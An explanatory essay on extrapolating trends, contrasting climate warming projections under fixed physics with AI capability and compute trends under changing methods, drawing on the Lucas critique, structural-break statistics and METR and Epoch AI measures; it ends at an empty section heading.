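# Fixed physical laws, changing AI methods and the limits of extrapolating trends

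## What has to stay the same for a past trend to predict the future?

Extrapolation means predicting future values by extending a pattern fitted to past data. Demographers and economists have long used it, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). They plot a measure of what AI systems can do against release dates, fit a line, and extend it to next year or 2030. Anyone who extrapolates assumes that whatever produced the past data will also produce the future data.

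In climate science, the assumption that the process behind a trend will stay the same has firm support. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation today exactly as it did in 1900, and energy that the Earth takes in but does not send back to space has to warm the oceans, land or air, or melt ice. Scientists can therefore project warming decades ahead for a given path of emissions. AI progress, by contrast, has come through a series of methods, or paradigms, each the dominant technique behind progress in its period. Developers changed or added to each one when they found something better. A trend fitted under one method may continue under the next, but no physical law guarantees that it will.

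*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the general point that a forecast from past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that generated those cases and the process that will generate the next one. Astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the system is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance. The paper is about forecasts of human extinction, which is much harder to predict than next year's test scores, but its point applies to both. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) also compares AI with a physical science, but on rigour rather than physics. It contrasts the models of climate science with the guesswork of pundits and chief executives about AI,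 and profiles Jaime Sevilla, who founded the research organisation Epoch AI to study trends in the field and wants it to follow the example of the climate economist William Nordhaus.

Strictly speaking, a climate projection is hardly an extrapolation. The climates of 2050 and 2100 lie outside all past data, as the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt pointed out in *¡AI Caramba!* (2024), and a purely statistical model has no energy balance to constrain it there. Weather forecasting offers a test of the difference between statistical and physical models. Zhang and Engelke, whose work Physics World describes, collected record-breaking heat, cold and wind from 2018 and 2020, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. They compared three leading AI weather models, which learn patterns from past weather, with a model that solves physical equations. The physical approach still performs better for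 extremes, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

### Laws, parameters and inputs

What exactly has to hold still? The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote down a general form that helps to answer this:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the system at time t, x stands for outside inputs, θ is a set of numbers that the statistician estimates from data, ε is random noise, and F is the law that relates them. Lucas called x the "forcing variables". Climate scientists use "forcing" in much the same way, for a change in the Earth's energy balance imposed from outside, for example by carbon dioxide or aerosols, and measured in watts per square metre. For the climate, F contains the conservation of energy, θ includes how strongly clouds and water vapour amplify a given warming,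 and x depends on what people burn. Physics fixes F but not x, so a change in the pace of warming, such as the recent one, need not involve any change in the laws.

For AI, a simple formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, can play the same role:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If developers multiply compute by ten every year while b stays constant, the average estimate of k, 0.168, implies that capability rises by about 0.39 points a year, which is a straight line when plotted against time. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

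If money or electricity runs short and a tenfold increase in compute takes two years instead of one, the slope halves, although the technology works just as before. If the parameters change, the same increase in compute produces a different gain. Estimates of k for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models run from 0.12 to 0.20, so a tenfold increase could add between 0.28 and 0.46 points. The law itself can also fail if developers find a way to raise capability that bypasses training compute. The formula has no term for that, so a statistician who keeps using it will attribute the whole gain to b. On a graph that shows only scores and dates, all three changes can look like the same kink.

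In statistics, a structural break is a point at which the level or slope of a trend changes because the process behind it has changed. A regime is a period in which the relation between inputs and results stays the same. After a single jump in level, the line runs parallel to its old course, so a forecaster who missed the jump is off by the same amount every year. Missing a change in slope is worse because the error grows. A shortage of chips, by contrast, bends the graph without ending the regime, and someone who tracks investment in chips may well foresee it.

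Breaks in a trend are easier to define than to recognise. Ho and colleagues tried to detect them by fitting two joined lines, letting the computer choose where they meet, and comparing the slopes. When they ran this procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas was criticising the large statistical models of national economies. Economists estimated the parameters θ from past data and then simulated the effects of a new policy with θ held fixed. But θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, people change their behaviour, and θ changes too. The Lucas critique is that a relation estimated under one set of behaviour need not hold under another.

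His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of inflation and economic activity to rise together. In Lucas's model a firm sees its own price at once but learns about prices in general only later. When its price goes up, it cannot tell whether customers want more of its product or whether everything has become dearer, so it hedges and produces somewhat more. Added up over all firms, this gives

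output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output 0.5% above trend (s = 0.5), and everyone expects 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above trend, and as long as expectations stay at 2%, inflation and output will have a stable relationship in the data. But if a government relies on this relationship and keeps inflation at 4% permanently, firms will come to expect 4% and the extra output will disappear. The slope s can also shrink if the general price level becomes more erratic, because firms learn to attribute most of the price changes they see to it.

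Applying Lucas's argument to AI is partly an analogy. He wrote about people responding to policy, and a footnote treats technological change as a separate source of drift in the parameters. But AI trends also depend on people's decisions. Developers choose how much to spend, which method to spend it on and which tests to aim for, and they choose differently once a method stops producing gains. A slope estimated while nearly all the money went into one method reflects that allocation.

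Lucas thought the problem seldom mattered for short-term forecasts, because forecasters keep refitting their equations to recent data. If θ is treated as a random walk, taking a small random step each period, forecasts for the next few quarters can be quite accurate. But the steps accumulate, so uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit. Some changes are also sudden. For example, a tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary alters people's spending habits immediately.

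*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* reproduces Karl Popper's argument that history can have no counterpart to theoretical physics, because the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by scientific methods. New AI methods are new knowledge, but the argument is stronger against predicting what the next method will be than against predicting how fast capability will rise. Capability could rise at a steady rate even if the methods behind it were surprising, and we can check the record to see whether it has.

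### Three methods and what drives each

Pretraining is the first stage of building a modern language model, which is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds the model text, has it assign probabilities to the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts the numbers to make the true continuation more likely. Repeating this over trillions of fragments gives the model grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning ability. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, the amount of data and the compute used. Despite their name, scaling laws are empirical observations that have held so far, like Moore's law for computer chips. They "are not physical laws", Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said in remarks reported by Analytics India Magazine.

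Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a pretrained model. Developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out long chains of intermediate steps, so no human has to write them. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that ended correctly. Progress now depends on factors that a scaling law for pretraining leaves out, such as the supply of checkable problems and the compute used for the attempts.

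Inference-time compute is the computing used when a model answers, rather than during training. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it answer a question fifty times and take the most common result. This often improves scores without changing the model. Nadella expected a new scaling law to emerge from this, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite*. Inference-time compute also makes a point on a graph harder to interpret, because one model can have several scores. Some entries in Ho and colleagues' table of capabilities specify the effort setting or the allowance for "thinking" as well as the model's name.

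A change of method in AI usually adds a new input to the existing ones. A reasoning model, for example, still needs pretraining, but much of its advantage comes from using more compute when it answers.

### Two ways to measure capability

Single tests, or benchmarks, are poorly suited to tracking long trends because models reach the top score on most of them within a few years, sometimes months. Two measures are meant to avoid this problem.

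METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, created the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take seconds (which of four files is a shell script?) and the longer ones include eight-hour projects in machine learning. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 others. Each AI model then made about eight attempts per task. For each model they fitted the curve

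chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, came out at 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes.

The lengths of the time horizons deserve less trust than their growth rate. If the sampled tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will hardly change. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizons to between a quarter and a sixth of their length, yet the doubling time stays almost the same. The horizons also depend on which humans are timed. On a set of METR's own coding problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) objects more fundamentally that human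 time does not capture every kind of difficulty, since AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and quickly completes other work that would take a person a very long time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. The fit estimates all three together for every model and benchmark, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult but have different slopes, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The fit doesn't use release dates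 or compute, so any straight-line trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption built into the method.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test, in which only comparisons are meaningful. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. That agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one with images, than their overall scores implied. Neither the index nor the time horizon covers much of the work that AI cannot yet do at all, and Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that the main danger of extrapolation lies there.

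### The cost of missing a change of slope

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over two years, that interval corresponds to growth of between 8-fold and 21-fold. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, well outside the interval. This can happen because the interval reflects chance in the choice of tasks and in the models' attempts, and is calculated assuming a single slope for the whole period.

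Suppose a quantity that has been doubling every seven months starts doubling every four. Over the next two years it grows 64-fold, but a forecaster who assumes the old rate predicts only about 11-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of six. That error keeps growing, reaching a factor of ten after 31 months and a factor of a hundred after 62. By contrast, if every time horizon were mismeasured by a factor of ten, which is 3.3 doublings, every forecast date would shift by the same 23 months at the seven-month pace, however far ahead it was.

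## What does fixed physics guarantee about the warming trend?

Climate scientists hardly dispute that global warming sped up around the early 1970s. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, found that in NASA's data the Earth warmed by about 0.04°C per decade from 1880 to 1973 and by about 0.20°C per decade after that. The laws of physics were the same in both periods. The usual explanation for the faster warming is that from about 1940 to 1970 aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, reflected enough sunlight to hide much of the warming from greenhouse gases.

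The warming trend can therefore change fivefold even though the physical laws are fixed. Those laws guarantee only that a given forcing causes a roughly calculable amount of warming.

### What physics fixes and what scientists have to estimate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a framework that boils down to one equation:

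N = F − λT

F is the forcing and T is the warming it has caused so far. N is the energy imbalance, the energy the Earth takes in minus the energy it sends back to space. λ is the extra energy the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. An IPCC diagram shows what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled overnight. At first the surface has not warmed, so N equals F. As the surface warms, the Earth radiates more and the imbalance shrinks. Warming stops when N reaches zero, at T = F/λ.

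Conservation of energy fixes how much energy the Earth has to store. Since 1971, about 91% of that energy has gone into the ocean, 5% into land, 3% into melting ice and 1% into the air. F for carbon dioxide comes from radiative transfer, the physics of how gases absorb and emit radiation. F grows with the logarithm of the gas's concentration, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, put that amount at 3.93 ± 0.47 W/m². The figure is uncertain partly because it includes quick adjustments of clouds, water vapour and plants to the extra gas.

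λ is much harder to pin down. Physicists can calculate how much more a warmer body radiates, but a warmer Earth also holds more water vapour, has less reflective ice and has different clouds. Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty. The chapter's best estimate is that changes in clouds trap another 0.42 W/m² for each degree of warming, but the range runs from −0.10 to 0.94, so a slight cooling effect is not quite excluded. Largely for this reason, the estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3°C with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

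Aerosols make F itself uncertain. Between 1750 and 2019, carbon dioxide added 2.16 W/m², with a range of 1.90 to 2.41. Aerosols subtracted about 1.1 W/m² over the same period, with a wider range of 0.4 to 1.7. Most of their effect comes from altering clouds, which is difficult to observe.

### How one law produces different trends

The ocean takes centuries to warm fully, so the eventual 3°C is a poor guide to the next few decades. Climate scientists use a second measure, the transient climate response. In this standard exercise, which the IPCC also plots, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year until it has doubled, which takes 70 years. The transient response is the warming at that moment, and the 2021 chapter's best estimate is 1.8°C. Dividing by the forcing gives a rule of thumb:

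1.8°C ÷ 3.93 W/m² ≈ 0.46°C for each W/m²

The rule works quite well for the past. Total human forcing reached 2.72 W/m² in 2019, for which the rule gives 1.25°C of warming and the chapter's fuller calculation gives 1.29°C. Both calculations rely on the estimated transient response, so they are not independent, but their agreement shows that the rule loses little by being simpler.

In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) cite estimates that human forcing grew by 0.4 W/m² per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 W/m² per decade in 2010–2019. Multiplying by 0.46 gives a warming trend of about 0.18°C per decade for the earlier period and just under 0.28°C for the later one. The later trend is 50% steeper because forcing grew faster, even though the physical law and its parameter stayed the same.

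If the transient response is 1.4°C or 2.2°C, the ends of its likely range, the later warming rate would be 0.21 or 0.34°C per decade. The ratio between the two periods' rates would still be 1.5, because the transient response cancels out. Someone who knows how the forcing has changed can therefore predict the relative change in the warming rate more accurately than the rate itself.

The steadiness of the warming trend also depends partly on how fast emissions have grown. In the 1% exercise, carbon dioxide grows exponentially while forcing depends on its logarithm, so forcing rises by a steady 0.56 W/m² per decade and the temperature climbs in nearly a straight line. The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen explains in *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026) that this is why the Earth's warming is, to a first approximation, roughly linear. If net carbon dioxide emissions fell to zero, studies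 indicate that warming would more or less stop, with no change in the physics.

Cumulative emissions are a better predictor of warming than the calendar, because the relation between tonnes of carbon dioxide and degrees of warming stays nearly the same when annual emissions change. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that follows the IPCC's methods, uses a median estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world now emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate carbon dioxide alone adds about 0.19°C per decade. If emissions halved, the warming they add per decade would halve too.

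### Has warming accelerated since 2013?

After the record heat of 2023, many people asked whether the rate of warming had changed again. Beaulieu and colleagues looked for breaks in four temperature records, three covering 1850–2023 and one starting in 1880. They used changepoint models, which resemble the joined lines that Ho and colleagues fitted to AI scores but allow for more than one break. They found the break around 1970 and, in most of the records, no later one.

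Detecting a break is difficult partly because the analyst doesn't know its date in advance. Anyone who searches all the years in a record for the largest change will find something, so a test has to allow for the search. Temperatures are also autocorrelated: a warm year tends to follow another warm year, and a run of warm years can look like a steeper trend. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately ignored autocorrelation, they found breaks around 2000 and 2012 that the proper analysis did not support. Similarly, a run of modest years after 1998 had led to talk of a "pause" in global warming, though there was no sound statistical evidence for one.

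A test can fail to detect a change that did occur. In the British HadCRUT record, the best-fitting slope rose from 0.19°C per decade in 1970–2012 to 0.29°C in 2013–2023, an increase of 53%. With only 11 years of data after the possible break, the slope would have had to reach 0.39°C per decade to be distinguishable from noise. Beaulieu and colleagues estimated that a 35% change starting around 2010 would become detectable only around 2035, so a forecaster who waited for detection would use the wrong slope for about 25 years.

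Foster and Rahmstorf tried to see the change sooner by reducing the noise. They modelled temperature as

temperature = smooth trend + volcanoes + El Niño + Sun + noise

El Niño is a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide, usually some months later. The procedure first draws a smooth curve through the data with a 20-year window. It then fits the remaining ups and downs to measurements of volcanic particles, Pacific temperatures and sunspots, each with its own delay, and subtracts the estimated effects. This makes it possible to draw a more accurate smooth curve, so the procedure repeats these steps. After four rounds the adjustments changed by less than 0.01°C.

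In the adjusted data, Foster and Rahmstorf found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five records they used. The rate after the break was 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade, depending on the record. In the raw data, the same test fell short of 95% confidence, even with 2024 included. Without 2023 and 2024, the adjusted data passed 95% confidence in only two of the five records.

Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, showed that Foster and Rahmstorf's noise model left some of the autocorrelation in the monthly data unexplained, including a seasonal pattern, which could in principle have created a false break. They reanalysed the same adjusted data with a more flexible noise model and a different test. The test measures how much better two slopes fit than one for every possible break date, then compares the largest improvement with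 what chance would produce. They found breaks at almost exactly the same dates.

| Record | Break in adjusted data | Rate before (°C per decade) | Rate after (°C per decade) | p-value, adjusted data | p-value, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | April 2013 | 0.17 | 0.36 | below 0.001 | 0.07 |
| NOAA | February 2013 | 0.16 | 0.36 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |
| HadCRU | February 2014 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.004 | 0.29 |
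| Berkeley | February 2014 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| ERA5 | February 2014 | 0.18 | 0.42 | below 0.001 | 0.10 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no break. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only one raw record shows a break, while all five adjusted records do. The reanalysis by Triacca and Pasini largely resolves the criticism about autocorrelation, but it can't show whether the adjustment is right because it starts from the same adjusted data.

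The statistician Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, objects to the adjustment because removing El Niño introduces errors that Foster and Rahmstorf did not carry through to their confidence levels. Asked whether the Earth had suddenly begun to warm faster, Lund answered, "There is no statistical evidence of that," according to Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* (2026). Lenssen considers the methods generally sound but also objects to the missing uncertainty. This omission matters most for the three records that depend on 2023 and 2024, since Foster and Rahmstorf concede that some of El Niño's effect may remain in those two years.

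Other scientists disagree about how fast the Earth is now warming. Zeke Hausfather of Berkeley Earth accepts that warming has accelerated but doubts that human-caused warming has reached 0.35°C per decade. He told Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, that removing the effect of El Niño is "more of an art than a science". Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania sees no acceleration over the past ten years and attributes the recent spikes to El Niño. Beaulieu finds the agreement between the five records reassuring but warns that the acceleration may be temporary.

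The estimated size of the change also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted a smooth curve as well as two joined lines. Both fit the data significantly better than a single straight line, but the curve gives a current rate of only 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade. They prefer the joined lines, which agree better with slopes calculated over moving ten-year windows. However, several other estimates are closer to the curve's rate. In the 2026 update, Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade for 2016–2025, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4, and the simple calculation from forcing gives nearly the same figure. It seems most likely that warming has accelerated from about 0.18 to somewhere near 0.3°C per decade, which is well short of a doubling.

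### Would a physical model have done better than a straight line?

A forecaster who in 2013 extended the old trend of 0.18°C per decade to 2025 would have predicted 0.22°C of further warming. The actual warming would be 0.32°C at a rate of 0.27°C per decade, or 0.43°C at Foster and Rahmstorf's typical rate of 0.36°C per decade. The forecast would have missed between a third and a half of the warming over 12 years, even though the laws of physics had not changed.

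Climate models allowed for a faster rate. Lenssen compared simulations from the latest generation of models, keeping those with a plausible transient response. Simulated warming averaged 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 and 0.30°C per decade in 2013–2025. The increase comes from the physics and the assumed emissions, since nobody fitted the 2013–2025 rate to observed temperatures from those years.

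This is a weaker test than it may seem. The individual simulations vary so much that the two sets of trends overlap, and a real world without any acceleration would also have fitted easily. The models also used actual forcings only up to 2014, then switched to a middle-of-the-road scenario whose designers could not have known how fast China would clean up its air or what the 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga would do. The recent record is therefore consistent with the models, but it would be too strong to say that they predicted it.

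The comparison over longer periods is similar. Under the same scenario, the IPCC projected warming of 0.16 to 0.36°C per decade between 2001–2020 and 2021–2040. Forster and colleagues reported in the 2026 update that the decade 2016–2025 was 0.32°C warmer than the one before, near the top of that range. El Niño and other natural fluctuations contributed to the increase.

A physical model's advantage over a straight-line extrapolation is that a forecaster can change its inputs. Before 2013, someone who expected governments to cut sulphur pollution quickly could have entered those cuts into a model, which would have projected faster warming. But the forecaster would still have had to predict pollution policy, which climate models don't do.

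### How far is the cause settled?

The leading explanation for the acceleration is cleaner air. Aerosols stay in the lower atmosphere for only several days, so their cooling effect weakens almost as soon as emissions fall, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates. In *Robust evidence for reversal of the trend in aerosol effective climate forcing*, Quaas, Jia, Smith and colleagues (2022) combined emissions inventories with satellite measurements of particles, cloud droplets and radiation, all of which indicated that aerosol cooling had weakened. They concluded that falling aerosols had added 0.1 to 0.3 W/m² of forcing since 2000, which by the rule of thumb comes to 0.05 to 0.14°C of warming.

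Emissions have continued to fall since then. New limits on sulphur in ship fuel took effect in January 2020, and sulphur dioxide from international shipping dropped from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020. Total sulphur dioxide emissions fell from about 81 million tonnes in 2019 to 69 million in 2025.

The sign of this effect is well established, but its size is uncertain. Foster and Rahmstorf did not try to identify the cause of the acceleration, and they describe the aerosol explanation as likely but not settled. The 2026 update identifies aerosols as the main driver of the acceleration in human-caused warming since 2000–2009. It also finds that the decline in aerosols has recently slowed, which has slightly reduced the rate of human-caused warming over the past three years. Carbon dioxide remains the largest contributor to that rate.

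Whether the recent acceleration can continue depends on its cause. Aerosols still offset about 0.96 W/m² in 2025, with a range of 0.40 to 1.58. The rule of thumb implies that removing all of them would add another 0.44°C of warming, after which this source of acceleration would be exhausted. Extending the steep slope of the past decade indefinitely in effect assumes that aerosol removal can continue without limit. Rahmstorf says of the near future in AGU's *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade* (2026) that if aerosols are the main cause, warming will slow again when their decline slows.

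Foster and Rahmstorf's best-known result, that the Earth will cross 1.5°C by about 2030, depends on the same condition. In a reply beneath Lenssen's commentary, Foster insisted that the result describes what would happen if the recent pace of warming continued, and is not a prediction. Foster wrote that whether that pace continues depends crucially on why the past decade warmed so fast.

Changes in clouds could alter the warming trend. The Earth's energy imbalance grew from 0.40 W/m² in 1976–1995 to 1.04 W/m² in 2006–2025, and a decline in low clouds, which reflect sunlight, is an important contributor. That decline could be due to fewer aerosols for droplets to form on, a warmer Earth, or natural fluctuations. If fewer aerosols are the cause, the forcing has risen, and the effect will fade as the air gets clean. If warming itself is thinning the clouds more than expected, λ is smaller than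 scientists thought, and every future tonne of carbon dioxide will cause more warming. The imbalance also jumped in 2023 and 2024 for reasons that researchers are still investigating.

Even the distinction between a forcing and a feedback is not always clear. The 2026 update treats wildfire smoke as a forcing, although climate change makes some fires worse. Human forcing rose by 0.13 W/m² in 2025, and 0.11 W/m² of that rise came from a reduction in smoke. A forcing trend fitted to a few recent years could therefore mostly reflect a bad fire season followed by a milder one.

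### Where the guarantee runs out

Fixed physical laws do even less to make forecasts based on local statistics reliable. Engineers size dams, bridges and flood defences from records of past river flows. They traditionally assumed stationarity, meaning that flows vary from year to year within a fixed range. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued that climate change had made this assumption unsafe as a default for planning. The physics governing water has not changed, but warming alters rainfall, snowmelt and evaporation, so the old range no longer applies.

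A small shift in the average can make extremes much more likely. For example, if a river's highest flow each year follows a bell curve and the average rises by half a standard deviation, a flood that had a 1% chance of occurring in any year now has about a 3.4% chance. The hundred-year flood then occurs roughly every 30 years. Real floods don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the example shows how a safety margin can fail even when it is based on a long, accurate record.

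The climate's parameters can also change as the Earth warms. The equilibrium estimate of 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide corresponds to a λ of about 1.3 W/m² per degree. If λ fell to 1.0, the same doubling would eventually cause 3.9°C of warming. In the 2021 chapter, Forster and colleagues concluded that λ will fall as the Earth gets hotter, and that clouds will probably amplify warming more as its geographical pattern changes over the coming decades. They had too little evidence to give a likely range for these changes. The warming measured so far therefore sets a firm lower limit on the eventual response to carbon dioxide but cannot, on its own, set an upper limit.

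Lucas saw a similar drift of parameters in economics, but climate scientists have more evidence to draw on. They can study the climates of the distant past, some much warmer or colder than today's, and simulate individual clouds in detail. This additional evidence lets them put the upper end of the very likely range at 5°C, though with only medium confidence.

Tipping points are the extreme case. Normally λ is positive, so warming makes the Earth shed more energy and the temperature settles. A part of the climate system reaches a tipping point when its own feedbacks become strong enough to keep a change going without further push. The Greenland ice sheet is a standard example. As its surface melts, it sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. Beyond some threshold, much of the ice would go on melting even if the global temperature stopped rising. The physics of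 ice would be the same on both sides of the threshold, but a trend fitted on one side would be of little use for predicting the other.

Lenssen mentions strong feedbacks or tipping points as a conceivable reason for the recent acceleration, alongside the decline in aerosols. The temperature record so far can be explained without either strong feedbacks or tipping points, because climate models also show faster warming in scenarios where people clean up sulphur pollution while greenhouse gases continue to rise.

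## How did deep learning and large-scale pretraining change AI's trend lines?

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers of adjustable numbers. It became the dominant method in AI in the early 2010s, and the amount of computing that researchers used began to grow much faster. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems published between 1952 and 2022. Where developers had not published a figure, the researchers calculated it from the size of the network or how long the chips ran. They expect most of their estimates to be right to within a factor of two, a small error on a scale from tens of thousands of operations to nearly 10²⁴.

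Straight lines fitted to the logarithm of training compute show that it doubled every 21.3 months between 1952 and 2009, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 2010 and 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months.

### A forecast made in 2009

A forecaster who extended the old trend from the end of 2009 to the start of 2020 would have predicted fewer than six doublings in compute, or about 50-fold growth, from 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a typical notable system to about 10¹⁶. The line fitted to the later systems gives about 3 × 10²¹ for the same date, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of roughly 300,000. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations. That was a record, but on the old trend typical systems would not have used that much until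 about 2064.

The forecaster could not have foreseen the faster growth from the old trend's error bars. The 95% interval for the old doubling time, 16 to 31 months, implies growth of 14-fold to 170-fold over ten years, but compute grew nearly three-million-fold on the later trend line. Two more years of data would hardly have helped, because adding the systems of 2010 and 2011 shortens the old doubling time only to 19.6 months.

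The trend in hardware seems to have changed much less. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and a smaller share to better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years (about 20 months) since 2023, which is close to the rate at which training compute grew before 2010.

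Deep learning made people want to buy more computing, because deep networks kept improving as they got bigger. Compute is an outside input in Lucas's sense, but here a new method made it grow faster. A forecaster who carefully tracked past spending would still have missed the faster growth, because past spending reflected what compute was worth under the old methods.

### Where to draw the line between eras

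Many people date deep learning from 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because by then researchers were already training networks on graphics chips and a few deep networks were highly competitive. The choice barely changes the slope, since the doubling time is 5.7 months starting from 2012 and 5.6 months starting from 2010.

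A second, more important boundary came in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, the first of a group of systems that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. Sevilla and colleagues treated these as a separate large-scale trend in which compute doubled every 9.9 months, while compute for the remaining systems continued to double every five to six months. On this reading, large companies' budgets caused a sudden increase in the amount of compute used but did not make it grow faster afterward.

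Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first picked out the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. A looser threshold raises the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32 but lengthens the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. However, they are not confident that these systems belong in a separate category at all.

Earlier analysts had assumed a single trend and reached very different results. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found from 15 systems that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Extending that trend for two years would have predicted more than 100-fold growth. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov found that growth had almost stopped, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues think that both analyses mixed the large-scale systems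 with the rest.

With three times as many compute estimates, Epoch AI later dropped the large-scale category and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest training runs when they were released. The new analysis showed a slowdown around 2018 instead of a jump in 2015. Frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only 4.2-fold a year after the slowdown. The 4.2-fold estimate leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and including these two systems lowers it to 3.3-fold.

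Even the compute estimates for those two systems are uncertain. If GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, then AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's more recent table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating the games it learned from, so the total depends heavily on whether those simulations count as training.

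### Pretraining and the growth of compute

Large-scale pretraining brought language models to the frontier of AI, but it did not make compute at the frontier grow faster. Compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, roughly twice as fast as for notable AI models in general. Epoch AI attributes the difference to language models starting small and catching up, reaching the frontier around mid-2020 with GPT-3. After that, compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year.

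The current estimate is nearly the same. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Extending the deep learning era's trend in 2020 would have produced a good forecast. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth rates of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

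The range is wide, but the 2009 forecast was wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Pretraining was a form of deep learning, and its results improved with extra compute in much the same way, so developers had no reason to change their pace of spending.

### The scaling law and its first version

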